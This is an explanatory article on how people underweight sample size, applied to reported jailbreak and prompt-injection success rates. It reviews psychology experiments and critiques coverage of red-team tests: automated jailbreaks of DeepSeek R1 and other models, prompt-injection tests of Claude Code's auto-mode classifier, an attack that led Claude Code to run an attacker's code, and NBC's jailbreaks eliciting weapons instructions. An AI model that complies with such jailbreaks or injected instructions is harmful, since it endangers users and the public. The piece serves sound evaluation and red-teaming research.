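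Small samples can also deserve more confidence than people give them. In another experiment in Tversky's manuscript, 50 students saw eight heads in 12 spins of a coin and judged the probability that it was a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the only other possibility was a type that lands heads 50% of the time, the correct answer was 64% and the median answer was 66%. When the other type lands heads 25% of the time, the correct answer was 99%, but the median answer was only 70%. The students apparently considered how well the sample fitted a 60% coin and paid little attention to how badly it fitted the other one. A developer might similarly hope that a repair has cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 25%. If the repair was as likely to have worked as to have had no effect, eight successes in 12 new trials would be strong evidence that it failed, despite the small sample.

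### One result or many

The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli claimed three centuries ago that "even the stupidest man" knows that more observations make a conclusion safer. *Intuitions About Sample Size* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 1997) argues that people do know this, but that the knowledge helps with only one of two kinds of task.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's main example is a small change to the hospital problem. The original asks which hospital has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born are boys. The changed version asks which hospital is more likely to have over 60% boys on a single day. Both have the same correct answer for the same reason. But the original is what they call a sampling distribution task, which concerns the spread of many samples, while the changed version is a frequency distribution task, which concerns how close a single sample comes to the truth.

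One review collected 35 studies in which participants chose between "larger", "smaller" and "no difference". In the six studies that asked about a single sample, a median of 76% of participants answered correctly. In the 29 that asked about many samples, the median was 33%, which is what random guessing would produce. The two sets of results hardly overlapped.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer suggest that people asked to describe the spread of many averages describe a single sample instead. In an experiment by Sedlmeier, some participants estimated the distribution of individual soldiers' heights, and others estimated the distribution of average heights across groups of soldiers. Averages vary much less than individual heights, but both sets of participants drew practically the same distribution. Gok and Goldstone (2024), in *How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations?*,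 treat this as an example of attribute substitution, in which people unknowingly replace a hard question with an easier one. They also cite recent classroom studies that found judgment by representativeness among students in Ghana, Serbia, Belgium and the United States.

An experiment by Well, Pollatsek and Boyce does not fit this explanation well. Participants read about two offices, one recording the heights of 25 men a day and the other 100. Only 8% correctly chose the smaller office when asked which would have more days with an average above six feet. But 56% correctly chose the larger one when asked which would have more days with an average within three inches of the national figure. That is close to the 59% who were right when asked which office would come closer to the national average on a single day. Questions about many samples are therefore not always harder than questions about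 one, but people do worst when they have to imagine how often extreme results occur among many samples.

People are usually good at judging how far to trust a single result, such as one jailbreak rate. Readers of a leaderboard or of a dozen papers on the same attack have a harder task, because they need to understand that the highest and lowest rates will tend to come from the smallest studies, even if all the studies measure the same true rate. Judging how much a result might change if the researchers repeated the study is also harder, because it requires imagining many samples.

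Even the reader of a single rate has a harder task than the participants who did well. In most of those choice tasks, participants only had to say which of two sample sizes was better, but an article about one study gives no second count for comparison. Kahneman and Tversky came closer to this situation with two decks of cards, one with two-thirds of its cards marked X and one with one-third. Three groups each saw a different sample from an unknown deck and judged how likely it was to be the deck with more X's. The median answer was 68% for 4 X's in 6 cards, and 70% for both 8 in 12 and 40 in 60. The correct answers were 80%, 94% and 99.9999%.

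Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also reviewed studies of single samples that used other measures, such as ratings of confidence. Sample size had a medium to large effect in most of them, and participants largely neglected it in only 4 of 35. These results don't contradict Griffin and Tversky, because people can take sample size into account and still give it too little weight.

### Sample size and population size

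Some people judge a sample by its size relative to the population, even when only the number of observations matters. In 1979 Maya Bar-Hillel described two urns to participants, one with 10 beads and one with 100, both with the same unknown proportions of red and green. Participants could draw 9 beads from the small urn or 15 from the large one, returning each bead before drawing the next, and then guess the more common color. Fifteen draws are better because returning each bead keeps the mixture unchanged, so the size of the urn makes no difference. But 72 of 110 participants preferred nine draws from the small urn.

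People who answered one of Bar-Hillel's problems apparently judged the sample by its share of the population. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer consider the evidence for this habit incomplete, because the results of two of her other problems do not seem to fit it. However, Evans and Bradshaw found a similar error in 1986.

Someone who judges a sample by the share of the population it covers might dismiss 500 jailbreak trials because attackers could write billions of prompts. That would be a mistake if the researchers drew their prompts at random, since the margin of error with 500 trials is practically the same whether the pool holds a million prompts or billions. The opposite mistake is to trust a study that used 50 of the 60 prompts in a small collection more than one that used 100 of 10,000.

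The share of a collection that a study tests does matter if the reader only wants to know the success rate within that collection. If a study tries 50 of 60 prompts once each, only ten results remain unknown, so the margin of error is almost 60% smaller than it would be for a very large collection. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 of the 520 AdvBench requests, where a random selection would have reduced the margin by only about 5%. Neither reduction applies to new requests from outside the collection.

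### Disbelief in large samples

Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond turned the neglect of sample size into a mathematical model in 2016. They call the error "non-belief in the law of large numbers", the law that the average of a growing number of independent observations approaches the true value. In their model, a person knows the true rate p but expects each study to behave as if it had a rate of its own, which chance has placed somewhere around p. The trials in the study then follow that substitute rate. If V is the variance of the substitute rates, the person expects observed rates to vary between studies with a variance of

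p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n) × V

The first term is the correct variance, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The second term grows toward V, so the person believes that even a very large study could easily miss the true rate.

For example, suppose the true rate is 50% and the substitute rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The person expects the results of five-trial studies to have a standard deviation of 26 points, when the correct figure is 22. The error grows with the number of trials, so the person expects 16 points instead of 7 with 50 trials, and 15 points instead of 2 with 500.

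The formula is equivalent to the design effect for clustered trials from the previous section, with V/(p(1 − p)) as the correlation ρ. In the example, ρ is 0.09, so the person treats 500 trials as if they were about 11 independent ones. This is an error if the trials are in fact independent, but it might be reasonable if the researchers produced all 500 prompts by rewording a few templates.

Decisions about gambles fit the model. Benartzi and Thaler offered students a bet with a 90% chance of winning 10 cents and a 10% chance of losing 50 cents, to be played 150 times. On average, the students estimated the chance of an overall loss at 24%, when it was 0.3%. Only 49% accepted the bet, but 90% said they would accept a single bet with the same distribution of winnings as the 150 plays combined.

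Other evidence fits less well. Klos, Weber and Weber asked people how likely the total from a repeated gamble was to fall within 100 euros of its expected value. The correct probability falls from 21% for 5 rounds to 7% for 50, but the average estimate rose from 47% to 58%, so people expected too much of the larger number of rounds. Benjamin concludes that people overestimate both how often a large sample comes very close to the true value and how often it misses by a wide margin, and that their answers depend on which of these outcomes the question brings to mind.

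### Too little weight, not none

To measure the usual error, Benjamin combined the results of 16 papers in which people judged samples from two possible sources, as in Griffin and Tversky's experiment. The estimated weights were 0.85 for the proportion and 0.41 for the sample size, and they were similar in experiments that paid participants for accuracy. A weight of 0.41 means that people use sample size, but much less than they should. In the earlier example, an attack's true rate is either 60% or 40%. A reader who gave sample size this weight and correctly felt 69% sure of the higher rate after 6 successes in 10 trials would feel about 89% sure after 60 in 100, when the correct figure is 99.97%.

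Average results can hide large differences in how people use sample size. Evans and Dusoir gave 48 participants 24 problems in which the sample size differed but the proportion did not. Fifteen participants used sample size in more than 20 of the problems, 22 ignored it in more than 20, and 11 were inconsistent. Some readers of jailbreak rates may likewise routinely allow for the number of trials, while others may never do so.

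People give sample size less weight when the smaller sample has the higher proportion. Evans and Dusoir also asked whether 8 heads in 10 tosses or 70 in 100 gave better evidence that a coin favored heads. More than two-thirds of the participants chose 8 in 10. The better evidence is 70 in 100, because a fair coin lands heads at least 70 times in only about 1 of every 25,000 sets of 100 tosses, but at least 8 times in about 5% of sets of 10. In similar problems with equal proportions, Evans and Pollard found that 65% to 81% of answers were correct. Readers may therefore see that 400 successes in 500 trials are better evidence than 4 in 5 and still find 8 in 10 more convincing than 70 in 100.

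People grasp the effect of sample size more easily when the outcome is extreme. Bar-Hillel changed the hospital problem to ask which of two hospitals, with 5 and 15 births a day, would have more days on which every baby was a boy. More than half of the participants correctly chose the smaller hospital. Such a day happens about 11 times a year at the smaller hospital and about once in 90 years at the larger one. Readers might similarly understand why 0 successes in 5 trials is weak evidence more easily than why 1 in 5 is, but these experiments did not test that.

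In the studies Benjamin reviewed, people inferred too little from a sample much more often than too much, and the shortfall grew with sample size. If the same is true of jailbreak rates, readers will tend to underrate large studies more than they overrate small ones. However, the participants knew which true rates were possible, and most judged coins, chips or cards they had no prior opinion about. Readers of a red-teaming report usually have to guess which rates are plausible, and may already believe that a particular model is weak.

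Feedback can teach people to give more extreme answers without teaching them to judge samples better. Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and the participants' excessive caution disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But when they moved on to a problem that untrained people usually judge about right, they drew conclusions that were too strong.

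## Scientists and journalists as readers of small studies

Most participants in those experiments were students. People who read jailbreak rates for work usually have more training and may do better. A few studies have tested similar readers, including psychologists, biomedical researchers, science journalists and people with doctorates.

### Predicting the next study

In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971, reprinted in 1982), Tversky and Kahneman asked 84 researchers a question about small samples. The respondents filled in a questionnaire at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association, so most of them presumably knew some statistics. They imagined they had tested 20 people and obtained a statistically significant result, meaning one so extreme that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. They then estimated the probability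 that the results from ten more people, analyzed separately, would also be significant.

The median answer was 85%, but the correct answer is about 48%. Only nine of the 84 researchers answered between 40% and 60%. The effect in the first experiment was 2.23 standard errors from zero. Halving the number of people makes the standard error √2 times larger, so an effect of the same size would be only 2.23/√2, or 1.58, standard errors from zero in the new group. A test for effects in the predicted direction requires at least 1.645 for significance, so the second experiment would fail slightly more often than it succeeds. Even if the true effect was as large as the observed one, an 85% chance of success would have required about 29 new people instead of ten.

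The same problem can arise with jailbreaks. Suppose an old jailbreak works half the time and a new version works in 15 of 20 trials, again a little over 2.23 standard errors above the old version's expected result. If a colleague runs ten more trials, at least nine have to succeed for the new result to be significant at the 5% level by itself, because the old jailbreak would succeed eight or more times in 5.5% of such studies. Even if the new version's true rate is 75%, the colleague will see nine or ten successes only 24% of the time. A researcher with the intuitions of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents would expect the improvement to hold up and might wrongly conclude from seven successes in ten that it had disappeared.

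Tversky and Kahneman's famous survey provides only thin evidence. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"*, calls their paper "shockingly sparse" on its method, sample and findings, and knows of no replication. Syed was reviewing Hong and Feldman's plan to ask lay people reworded versions of the questions. No results from that plan seem to have appeared. The plan also varies the sample sizes. Tversky and Kahneman used only one sample size per scenario, so their survey cannot show whether researchers would have answered differently about larger groups. Some respondents may also have mistakenly believed that a result significant at the 5% level has roughly a 95% chance of recurring.

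For *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, Dingledine (2018) gave the hospital problem to faculty, postdoctoral fellows, graduate students and senior technicians in three science departments of a medical school. Of the 44 who replied, 18 (41%, 95% Wilson interval 28% to 56%) correctly chose the smaller hospital, 23 expected practically no difference and three chose the larger one. About a fifth of the students in the original study had answered correctly. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but Dingledine gives it little weight because the comparison was so small.

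Dingledine also told some researchers that the US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, sparsely populated and traditionally Republican, and asked what they made of this. Others read the same description of the counties with the highest rates. Both descriptions are true, because a small population makes a very high or very low rate more likely by chance. One researcher in the first group pointed out that smaller samples vary more, and a few others mentioned small numbers in some way. Most suggested causes such as a better diet or less stress. In the second group, nobody mentioned small numbers, and the most common explanations were poor access to health care and contaminated groundwater. Readers of a jailbreak leaderboard might also find technical explanations for rankings that are due to chance.

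### Journalists rating study summaries

In *How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?*, Bottesini, Aschwanden and colleagues (2023) tested 181 mostly US-based journalists who at least sometimes cover science or related subjects. Each read eight one-paragraph summaries of invented psychology studies, drawn at random from a set of 22, and rated how trustworthy and newsworthy each study was on scales from −3 to +3.

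The researchers varied four features of the summaries independently. Each summary described a study with either 50 to 89 participants or 500 to 1,000. The participants were a convenience sample, such as local volunteers, or a more representative one, such as people from across the country. The p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, was just below the usual 5% threshold or far below it. The researcher quoted in the summary worked at a more prestigious university, such as Yale, or a less prestigious one, such as East Carolina University.

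Sample size was the only feature with a robust influence. Godoy Bottesini's dissertation, *Research Practices in Psychology and How We Communicate About Them* (2022), includes an earlier version of the paper and gives the detailed results. The larger samples raised trustworthiness by 0.73 points (95% interval 0.61 to 0.85) and newsworthiness by 0.59 points (0.45 to 0.72). A lower p-value raised each rating by only 0.15 points, and the university's prestige made no difference. The published paper describes the effects of p-values and representative samples as inconclusive but probably quite small.

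Some journalists also gave higher trustworthiness ratings overall than others, and this accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ratings, compared with about 7% for all four features together. When asked how they usually judge a finding, two-thirds mentioned sample size. One wrote that it was a red flag if a researcher insisted that a "study of 40 college kids is representative".

The recruitment method may have made the journalists look more careful than their profession as a whole. Christie Aschwanden, a coauthor and science journalist, recruited them through her professional network and asked its members to suggest others. She has written extensively about the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings in psychology do not hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. According to the paper, journalists in her network probably know more than most about such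 problems, which it calls an "Aschwanden effect". Its conclusions therefore cover only US-based science journalists who are at least somewhat familiar with these problems.

The participants also knew that researchers were studying their judgment. Afterwards, about 55% correctly guessed that sample size was one of the features the researchers had varied. Some may have marked down small studies because they thought this was the right answer, and might be less strict when working to a deadline.

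Other evidence suggests that journalists often misread research. In *Improving science literacy in the newsroom*, Berger, Kerkhof and Noske (2026) showed some of 260 German journalists a short video on how to check a study's funding, sample, statistics, causal claims and graphics. Those who watched it wrote correct headlines for 64% of news stories about studies, compared with 36% among those who didn't watch it. Because the video covered five subjects, it is unclear from the improvement how many of the errors came from ignoring sample size.

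### Readers with and without doctorates

*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar test with a much larger contrast in sample size. Participants acted as jurors and read about invented criminal cases in which a witness's memory was in doubt. Each case included a summary of a memory study that supported the defense and had either about 10 or about 1,000 participants. The jurors rated their confidence in the study's findings and in the suspect's guilt on 100-point scales.

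One experiment also varied whether the researchers had preregistered the memory study (published their plan in advance). The other varied whether the memory study was an original study, a replication or a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. Wiechert and colleagues ran both experiments with people who had doctorates and again with people who did not. After exclusions, each of the four groups had 89 to 91 people.

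| Readers | Also varied | Mean confidence, about 1,000 participants | Mean confidence, about 10 participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With doctorates | Preregistration | 69.9 | 43.1 | 26.8 |
| With doctorates | Type of study | 72.5 | 49.8 | 22.7 |
| Without doctorates | Preregistration | 68.4 | 52.5 | 15.9 |
| Without doctorates | Type of study | 64.5 | 54.2 | 10.3 |

All four groups trusted the larger studies more. The difference was about twice as large among people with doctorates, mainly because they had less confidence in the small studies. Preregistration had no clear effect on readers with or without doctorates, and only those with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses more than original studies. The doctorates could be in any subject, so these readers may not have had training in statistics.

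Sample size had no detectable effect on the guilt ratings, which stayed close to the middle of the scale. People who had more confidence in the research were no more likely to consider the suspect innocent. Readers of a red-teaming report might likewise notice that a study is small and still make the same decision about publishing a story or releasing a model. But Wiechert and colleagues warn against reading much into this result. The participants' verdicts had no consequences, and a general finding about memory is weak evidence of whether a particular suspect is guilty. A jailbreak rate usually bears more directly on the reader's decision. The journalists did find larger studies more newsworthy.

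### Noticing the count and giving it enough weight

Participants in the older and newer studies had different tasks, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Rating a study with 1,000 participants above one with 10 only requires knowing that larger samples are better. Scientists know this. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* (2024) reports a survey in which 215 psychological scientists rated a large sample as the best of nine predictors of whether a finding would replicate, although the paper itself argues that effect size is a better predictor. Predicting how a second experiment will turn out requires knowing how much small samples vary, and a reader can know that larger samples are better without having much idea of this. That task is closer to the questions about many samples that Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found people answer badly.

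The newer experiments cannot show whether readers gave sample size the right weight, because their rating scales had no correct answers. Samples of 500 to 1,000 participants are roughly ten times as large as samples of 50 to 89, so their estimates would be about three times as precise, but there is no statistical rule for converting that precision into points of trustworthiness. Griffin and Tversky's students also gave sample size some weight, though far too little, and on a scale like this their ratings could have looked much the same as those of readers who weighed it perfectly.

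The journalists' task was also ambiguous, because the p-value did not depend on the sample size. *How do science journalists decide whether a psychology study is worth covering?*, from The Journalist's Resource, prints one of the summaries in full. It describes an experiment on 550 students with a p-value of 0.001. An experiment on 55 students would need an effect about three times as large to reach the same p-value. A journalist who rated the two about equally might have ignored sample size or been impressed by the larger effect that the smaller study implied. Jailbreak rates allow a clearer test, because researchers can change the sample size without changing the rate.

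The experiments probably made sample size easier to notice than it is in ordinary reading. Every summary gave the number of participants, and 10 of the journalists' 22 summaries had a sentence that began with that number in digits, which breaks a style rule most American journalists know. The participants could also compare several summaries. Wiechert and colleagues' readers apparently saw the same research topic in every condition, so the sample size was one of the few things that changed. Before starting, those readers had read a glossary and had to pass a comprehension check. Someone reading a news story about a jailbreak usually sees only one result, with no explanation.

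Existing data could partly answer this objection. Wiechert and colleagues showed the summaries in random order and have published their data, so other researchers could analyze only the first summary each person read. If people who started with a 10-person study were almost as confident as those who started with a 1,000-person study, much of the effect would come from comparing summaries. In each group, only about 45 people started with each study size, so only a fairly large effect would show up clearly.

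Readers may also apply a rule from one kind of study to another. Godoy Bottesini suggests that some journalists regard psychology studies with fewer than 100 participants as particularly untrustworthy. A journalist who applied the same cutoff to the number of attacks per model would dismiss even the clear difference between 50 successes in 50 attacks on one model and 13 in 50 on another.

### The evidence on readers of AI results

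No published experiment appears to have tested how the number of trials affects the way safety researchers, journalists or the public interpret attack success rates or AI benchmark scores. Chouldechova and colleagues, among others, have studied whether attack success rates are valid and comparable, a separate question from how readers interpret them.

The closest studies of AI audiences addressed other questions. In *More than Marketing?* (2024), researchers interviewed 19 people in academia, policy and industry about their use of benchmarks. The interviewees found published scores useful for comparing models but often needed further tests before choosing one. This suggests some healthy caution, but they could just as easily have doubted a benchmark's relevance to their own work as its size. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared people's views before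 and after they read briefings on AI systems. It varied whether the briefings described the systems in human terms, and a similar experiment could instead vary the number of trials they report.

One experiment gave people an AI system's results as a count. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) studied how people use AI to detect lies, and told some participants that the AI had identified the right person in one of five sets of transcripts, "which is equal to a 20% accuracy rate". Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the AI may have looked worse than guessing. But guessing would produce one or no correct answers in five sets 46% of the time, and 20 or fewer in 100 sets well under 1% of the time. Participants would have had good reason to distrust an AI with 20 correct answers in 100, but had much less reason to distrust this one. Comparing their reactions to the two counts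 would have measured their sensitivity to sample size, but the experiment was about the effects of disclosing an AI's quality.

According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, only 16% of the benchmark studies in a recent review used statistical methods to compare models. This gives indirect grounds for concern about how AI researchers read small studies, but they may leave out statistical tests out of habit or lack of time and still be wary of small differences in other people's papers.

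The claim that readers of jailbreak rates give too little weight to the number of trials is therefore inferred from studies of other subjects. It seems most secure for readers without statistical training, who closely resemble the participants in the coin and urn experiments. It is less certain for safety researchers, who may understand trials better than most scientists do. Many of them have also seen how much a model's answers can vary. They may also have firm opinions about particular models and attacks, which could lead them either to discount a misleading small study or to trust it too much.

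### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would give safety researchers, journalists and members of the public a short report in which 80% of attempts to jailbreak a model succeeded. A quarter of each group would read that the count was 4 of 5, a quarter 40 of 50 and a quarter 400 of 500. The rest would see only the percentage. The report would include an explanation that the researchers fixed the number of attacks in advance and drew the prompts at random from a large pool, so that the binomial model applied.

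Each person would read one report before seeing any other, as most people do outside the laboratory. They would first give their best estimate of the true rate, which would reveal any denominator neglect. They would then judge how likely the true rate is to lie between 70% and 90%, and how likely a second study of the same size is to find a rate of 60% or less. These questions have correct answers for a reader who initially considered every true rate equally likely:

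| Count | Chance that the true rate is 70–90% | Chance that a repeat study finds 60% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 47% | 42% |
| 40 of 50 | 92% | 2% |
| 400 of 500 | Over 99.9% | Practically zero |

If readers ignored sample size, their average estimate of the true rate would be the same however many trials the study had. If the averages were instead 60%, 65% and 70%, readers would have noticed the number of trials but given it far too little weight, trusting the five-trial study too much and the larger ones too little. Had the same readers rated trustworthiness on a scale, they might simply have appeared sensitive to sample size.

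Some readers will reasonably start with other expectations, for example because they know most attacks on a certain model fail. The researchers could ask readers about these expectations before showing them the report and calculate a benchmark for each reader. The differences between counts would be informative even without this step, because random assignment would give the groups similar expectations on average.

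The readers who saw only a percentage would also estimate how many attacks it was based on. The researchers could then tell them there were only five and ask the same questions again. If these readers became much less confident, the missing count would be a large part of the problem, but if their answers hardly changed, printing the count would do little good by itself. At the end, all the readers could see the three counts together, to show how much the results of the earlier experiments depended on letting people compare counts.

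A second version should use reports in which no attack succeeded. If all rates were equally likely at the start, the chance that the true rate is below 5% is only about 26% after 0 successes in 5 trials, but 93% after 0 in 50. The journalists should also write a headline, and the safety researchers should say whether they would delay the model's release, because Wiechert and colleagues found that confidence in a study does not always match the decision based on it.

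The main practical difficulty is recruiting enough readers. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the experiment needs about 100 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two counts. With four versions and three kinds of reader, it needs 1,200 people, including 400 safety researchers. Bottesini and colleagues took three months to collect 186 complete responses from journalists, and they offered each a $25 gift card. A smaller experiment could compare only 4 of 5 with 400 of 500. The correct answers to the question about the true rate differ by more than 50 points between those counts, so about 100 safety researchers, 50 for each count, would be enough to distinguish readers who respond fully to sample size from readers who ignore it.

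## How red-teaming counts are reported in papers and the news

Readers can consider the number of trials only if the writer reports it. When writing about three well-publicized tests from 2025 and 2026, some writers gave the number, while others left it out or described it as a count of something else.

### Fifty requests to DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was in the news because it rivaled the best American models and had reportedly cost far less to train. Researchers at the US technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested how easily they could jailbreak it. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400, and ran a program that searched for a way to jailbreak the model on each one. Software flagged refusals, and people checked the successes. The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests.

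The researchers ran the same test on five other models. Among them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 48 of the 50 requests (96%), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 18 (36%) and OpenAI's o1 with 13 (26%).

Because the researchers drew the requests at random, the result is also evidence about the 350 they didn't try. If R1 could have resisted the program on 22 of the 400 requests, a random 50 would have included at least one of those 22 about 95% of the time, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the program would have succeeded on at least 379. Cisco went a little further and wrote that every prompt "from the HarmBench set" had gotten an affirmative answer, although the team had tried only an eighth of the set.

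As calculated earlier, chance could easily explain the gap between R1 and Llama 3.1, but not the one between R1 and o1. The gap between R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far too large to be chance. Claude's 18 and o1's 13 are too close to rank the two models, because equally vulnerable models would differ by at least five requests about 39% of the time.

Cisco concluded that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models", which had shown at least partial resistance. Llama had resisted two of the 50 requests. One commenter under the post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o did not do much better than R1, and another cited a rate of 86% for ChatGPT. That would be 43 of 50, seven fewer than R1, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. R1 was probably weaker than GPT-4o against this attack, but the contrast was hardly stark.

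Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Even 5,000 requests per model could not have shown this, because the six models differed in many ways besides training cost. A third commenter asked how confident Cisco was in that claim.

News reports generally included the number of prompts, 50. The Fortune article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) gave it in the text but not in the headline. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* put "zero out of 50" directly under the headline. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gave the number of prompts and named all six models. Anyone who knew how to calculate a confidence interval could have done so from any of these articles.

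The articles differed more in their choice of comparison. Dyos compared R1's 100% only with o1's 26%. The counts fully support that contrast, but a reader could easily have concluded that R1 was exceptionally weak. Tangermann also mentioned Llama's 96% and wrote that Llama had "flunked almost as badly", a claim the counts support, though they don't support a stronger one.

Some writers also changed what the 50 referred to. Cisco counted a success when the program found a jailbreak for a request, however many attempts that took. SecurityWeek reported that all the jailbreak attempts had succeeded, and Dyos described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, or "trick questions". A reader of either article might believe that any trick question worked on R1 every time, which Cisco did not measure.

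Newer models have since replaced all six. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported their tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every direct harmful request, but their three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject area. They do not state how many requests they made. However, two of the jailbreaks had an overall success rate of 99.6%, and it takes at least 223 trials to produce a rate that rounds to this figure. The minimum could be lower if the researchers averaged the rates for several subject areas, so readers cannot reliably infer the number of trials from the percentage.

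### No successes in 720 attempts, then four in five

Claude Code is an Anthropic program that writes and runs code on a user's computer. In its auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the program's actions so that the user doesn't have to. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026, it published test results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of the results concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI will read, such as a web page.

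Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a similar mode of the rival program Codex, had an attack success rate of 5.83% (42 of 720).

As calculated earlier for a test of this size, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4% per attempt in the same scenarios and about 4% in new scenarios of the same kind. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on how many scenarios produced the 42 successes, which could be as few as five. If the two products were equally vulnerable, five scenarios that each broke only one of them would all break the same one about 6% of the time. If the successes came from a dozen scenarios, the evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is more vulnerable would be very strong. Anthropic's text gives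 the percentage but not the number of scenarios.

The test could show even less about the benefit of auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09% against its latest models with auto mode off. That fits two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 on each of three models). A fall from two successes to none could easily be due to chance.

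The same post reports the counts from another experiment well. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and showed each one a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). The post also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. With those two numbers, a reader can make a paired comparison and rule out chance as an explanation for the difference.

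Public statements about the prompt injection test were less careful. According to the security researcher Johann Rehberger, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that layered defenses could reduce such attacks to approximately zero, and shared a chart with a success rate of "0.00%". The two decimal places suggest more precision than the test had, because the lowest nonzero rate possible with 720 attempts was 0.14%, or one success. The company's post was more cautious and warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

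Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quoted the 720 attempts and asked for more independent confirmation. Willison also described a possible attack that auto mode might not stop. Willison doubted that the scenarios covered enough kinds of attack, but did not question the number of attempts.

Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported a successful attack on one of the three Claude models. The attack began with a user's ordinary request to summarize a web page and ended with Claude Code running the attacker's code. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and that a second version succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in the other.

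In the introduction, Rehberger gives a success rate of 60–80% and immediately adds that the sample was small. Rehberger later writes, "I got attack success rates up to 80% using a small sample size." The coverage used Rehberger's phrase "up to 80%", but many readers saw it without the rest of the sentence.

The "up to" figure is the highest of three results, and the highest result from several small studies tends to be too high. If each of the three versions had a true success rate of 60%, there would be about a 71% chance that at least one succeeded four or more times in five runs. Together, the three versions succeeded in 10 of 15 runs, or 67%. If they were equally effective, the 95% Wilson interval for their common rate would be 42% to 85%.

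Reports of the attack varied in how much of this they passed on:

- The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* opened with "up to 80%" but later explained that Rehberger had tried three variants five times each. It also quoted his remark that the results were "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".
- Cyber Security News gave the whole range of 60% to 80% and called the experiment a "limited lab test".
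- Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, wrote that Rehberger claimed the attack "works 80% of the time", without "up to", the number of runs or the caveat.
- Crosley gave each count and repeated the caveat.

Rehberger's result is compatible with Trajectory Labs' earlier 0% because the two tests measured different true rates, although Security Arsenal's *Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) claimed that the new result "directly contradicts" the earlier one. Trajectory Labs estimated how often a fixed set of attacks would succeed. Those attacks had been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were new to the later models. Rehberger set out to break auto mode on Opus 5 and then measured how often the finished attack worked. If one attack in a thousand can be made to work, a test of 72 scenarios will usually miss it, and a skilled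 attacker who finds it may then succeed most of the time.

Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the attacker. On that view, Rehberger's attack belongs to a category that the commissioned test did not cover. The headline of a German article, *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026), contrasts 0.00% in the test with 80% in the attack. But Cornelißen gives the 720 attempts in the first paragraph and says in the second that both figures are correct.

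Five runs per version were enough to support Rehberger's main conclusion, that auto mode is no substitute for running the program in an isolated environment. The exact confidence interval for three successes in five runs starts at 15%, a success rate far too high for a user to ignore. The runs were too few to show that one version was better than another, or that the attack works 80% rather than 40% of the time.

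### Twenty tests of GPT-5

For *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025), NBC News reporters did their own red-teaming. They gave several OpenAI models the same jailbreak, followed by questions the models would normally refuse, such as how to make a dangerous poison. They also tried the jailbreak on models from four other companies. The table shows how much readers can work out about each rate from the article.

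| Model | Reported result | Number of trials | What readers can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| oss-20b and oss-120b, together | Jailbroken 97.2% of the time | 250 (243 successes) | 95% Wilson interval of 94–99% |
| o4-mini | Jailbroken 93% of the time | Not given | At least 14 trials |
| GPT-5-mini | Jailbroken 49% of the time | Not given | At least 35 trials |
| GPT-5 | Refused every time | 20 | 95% upper limit of 14% |
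| Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok | All refused | "A series of questions" | No useful limit |

Each minimum number of trials is the smallest that could produce the rounded percentage. For example, a rate of 93% requires at least 14 trials, 13 of them successful. NBC News probably ran many more trials than the minimum, since it reports hundreds of harmful answers in total.

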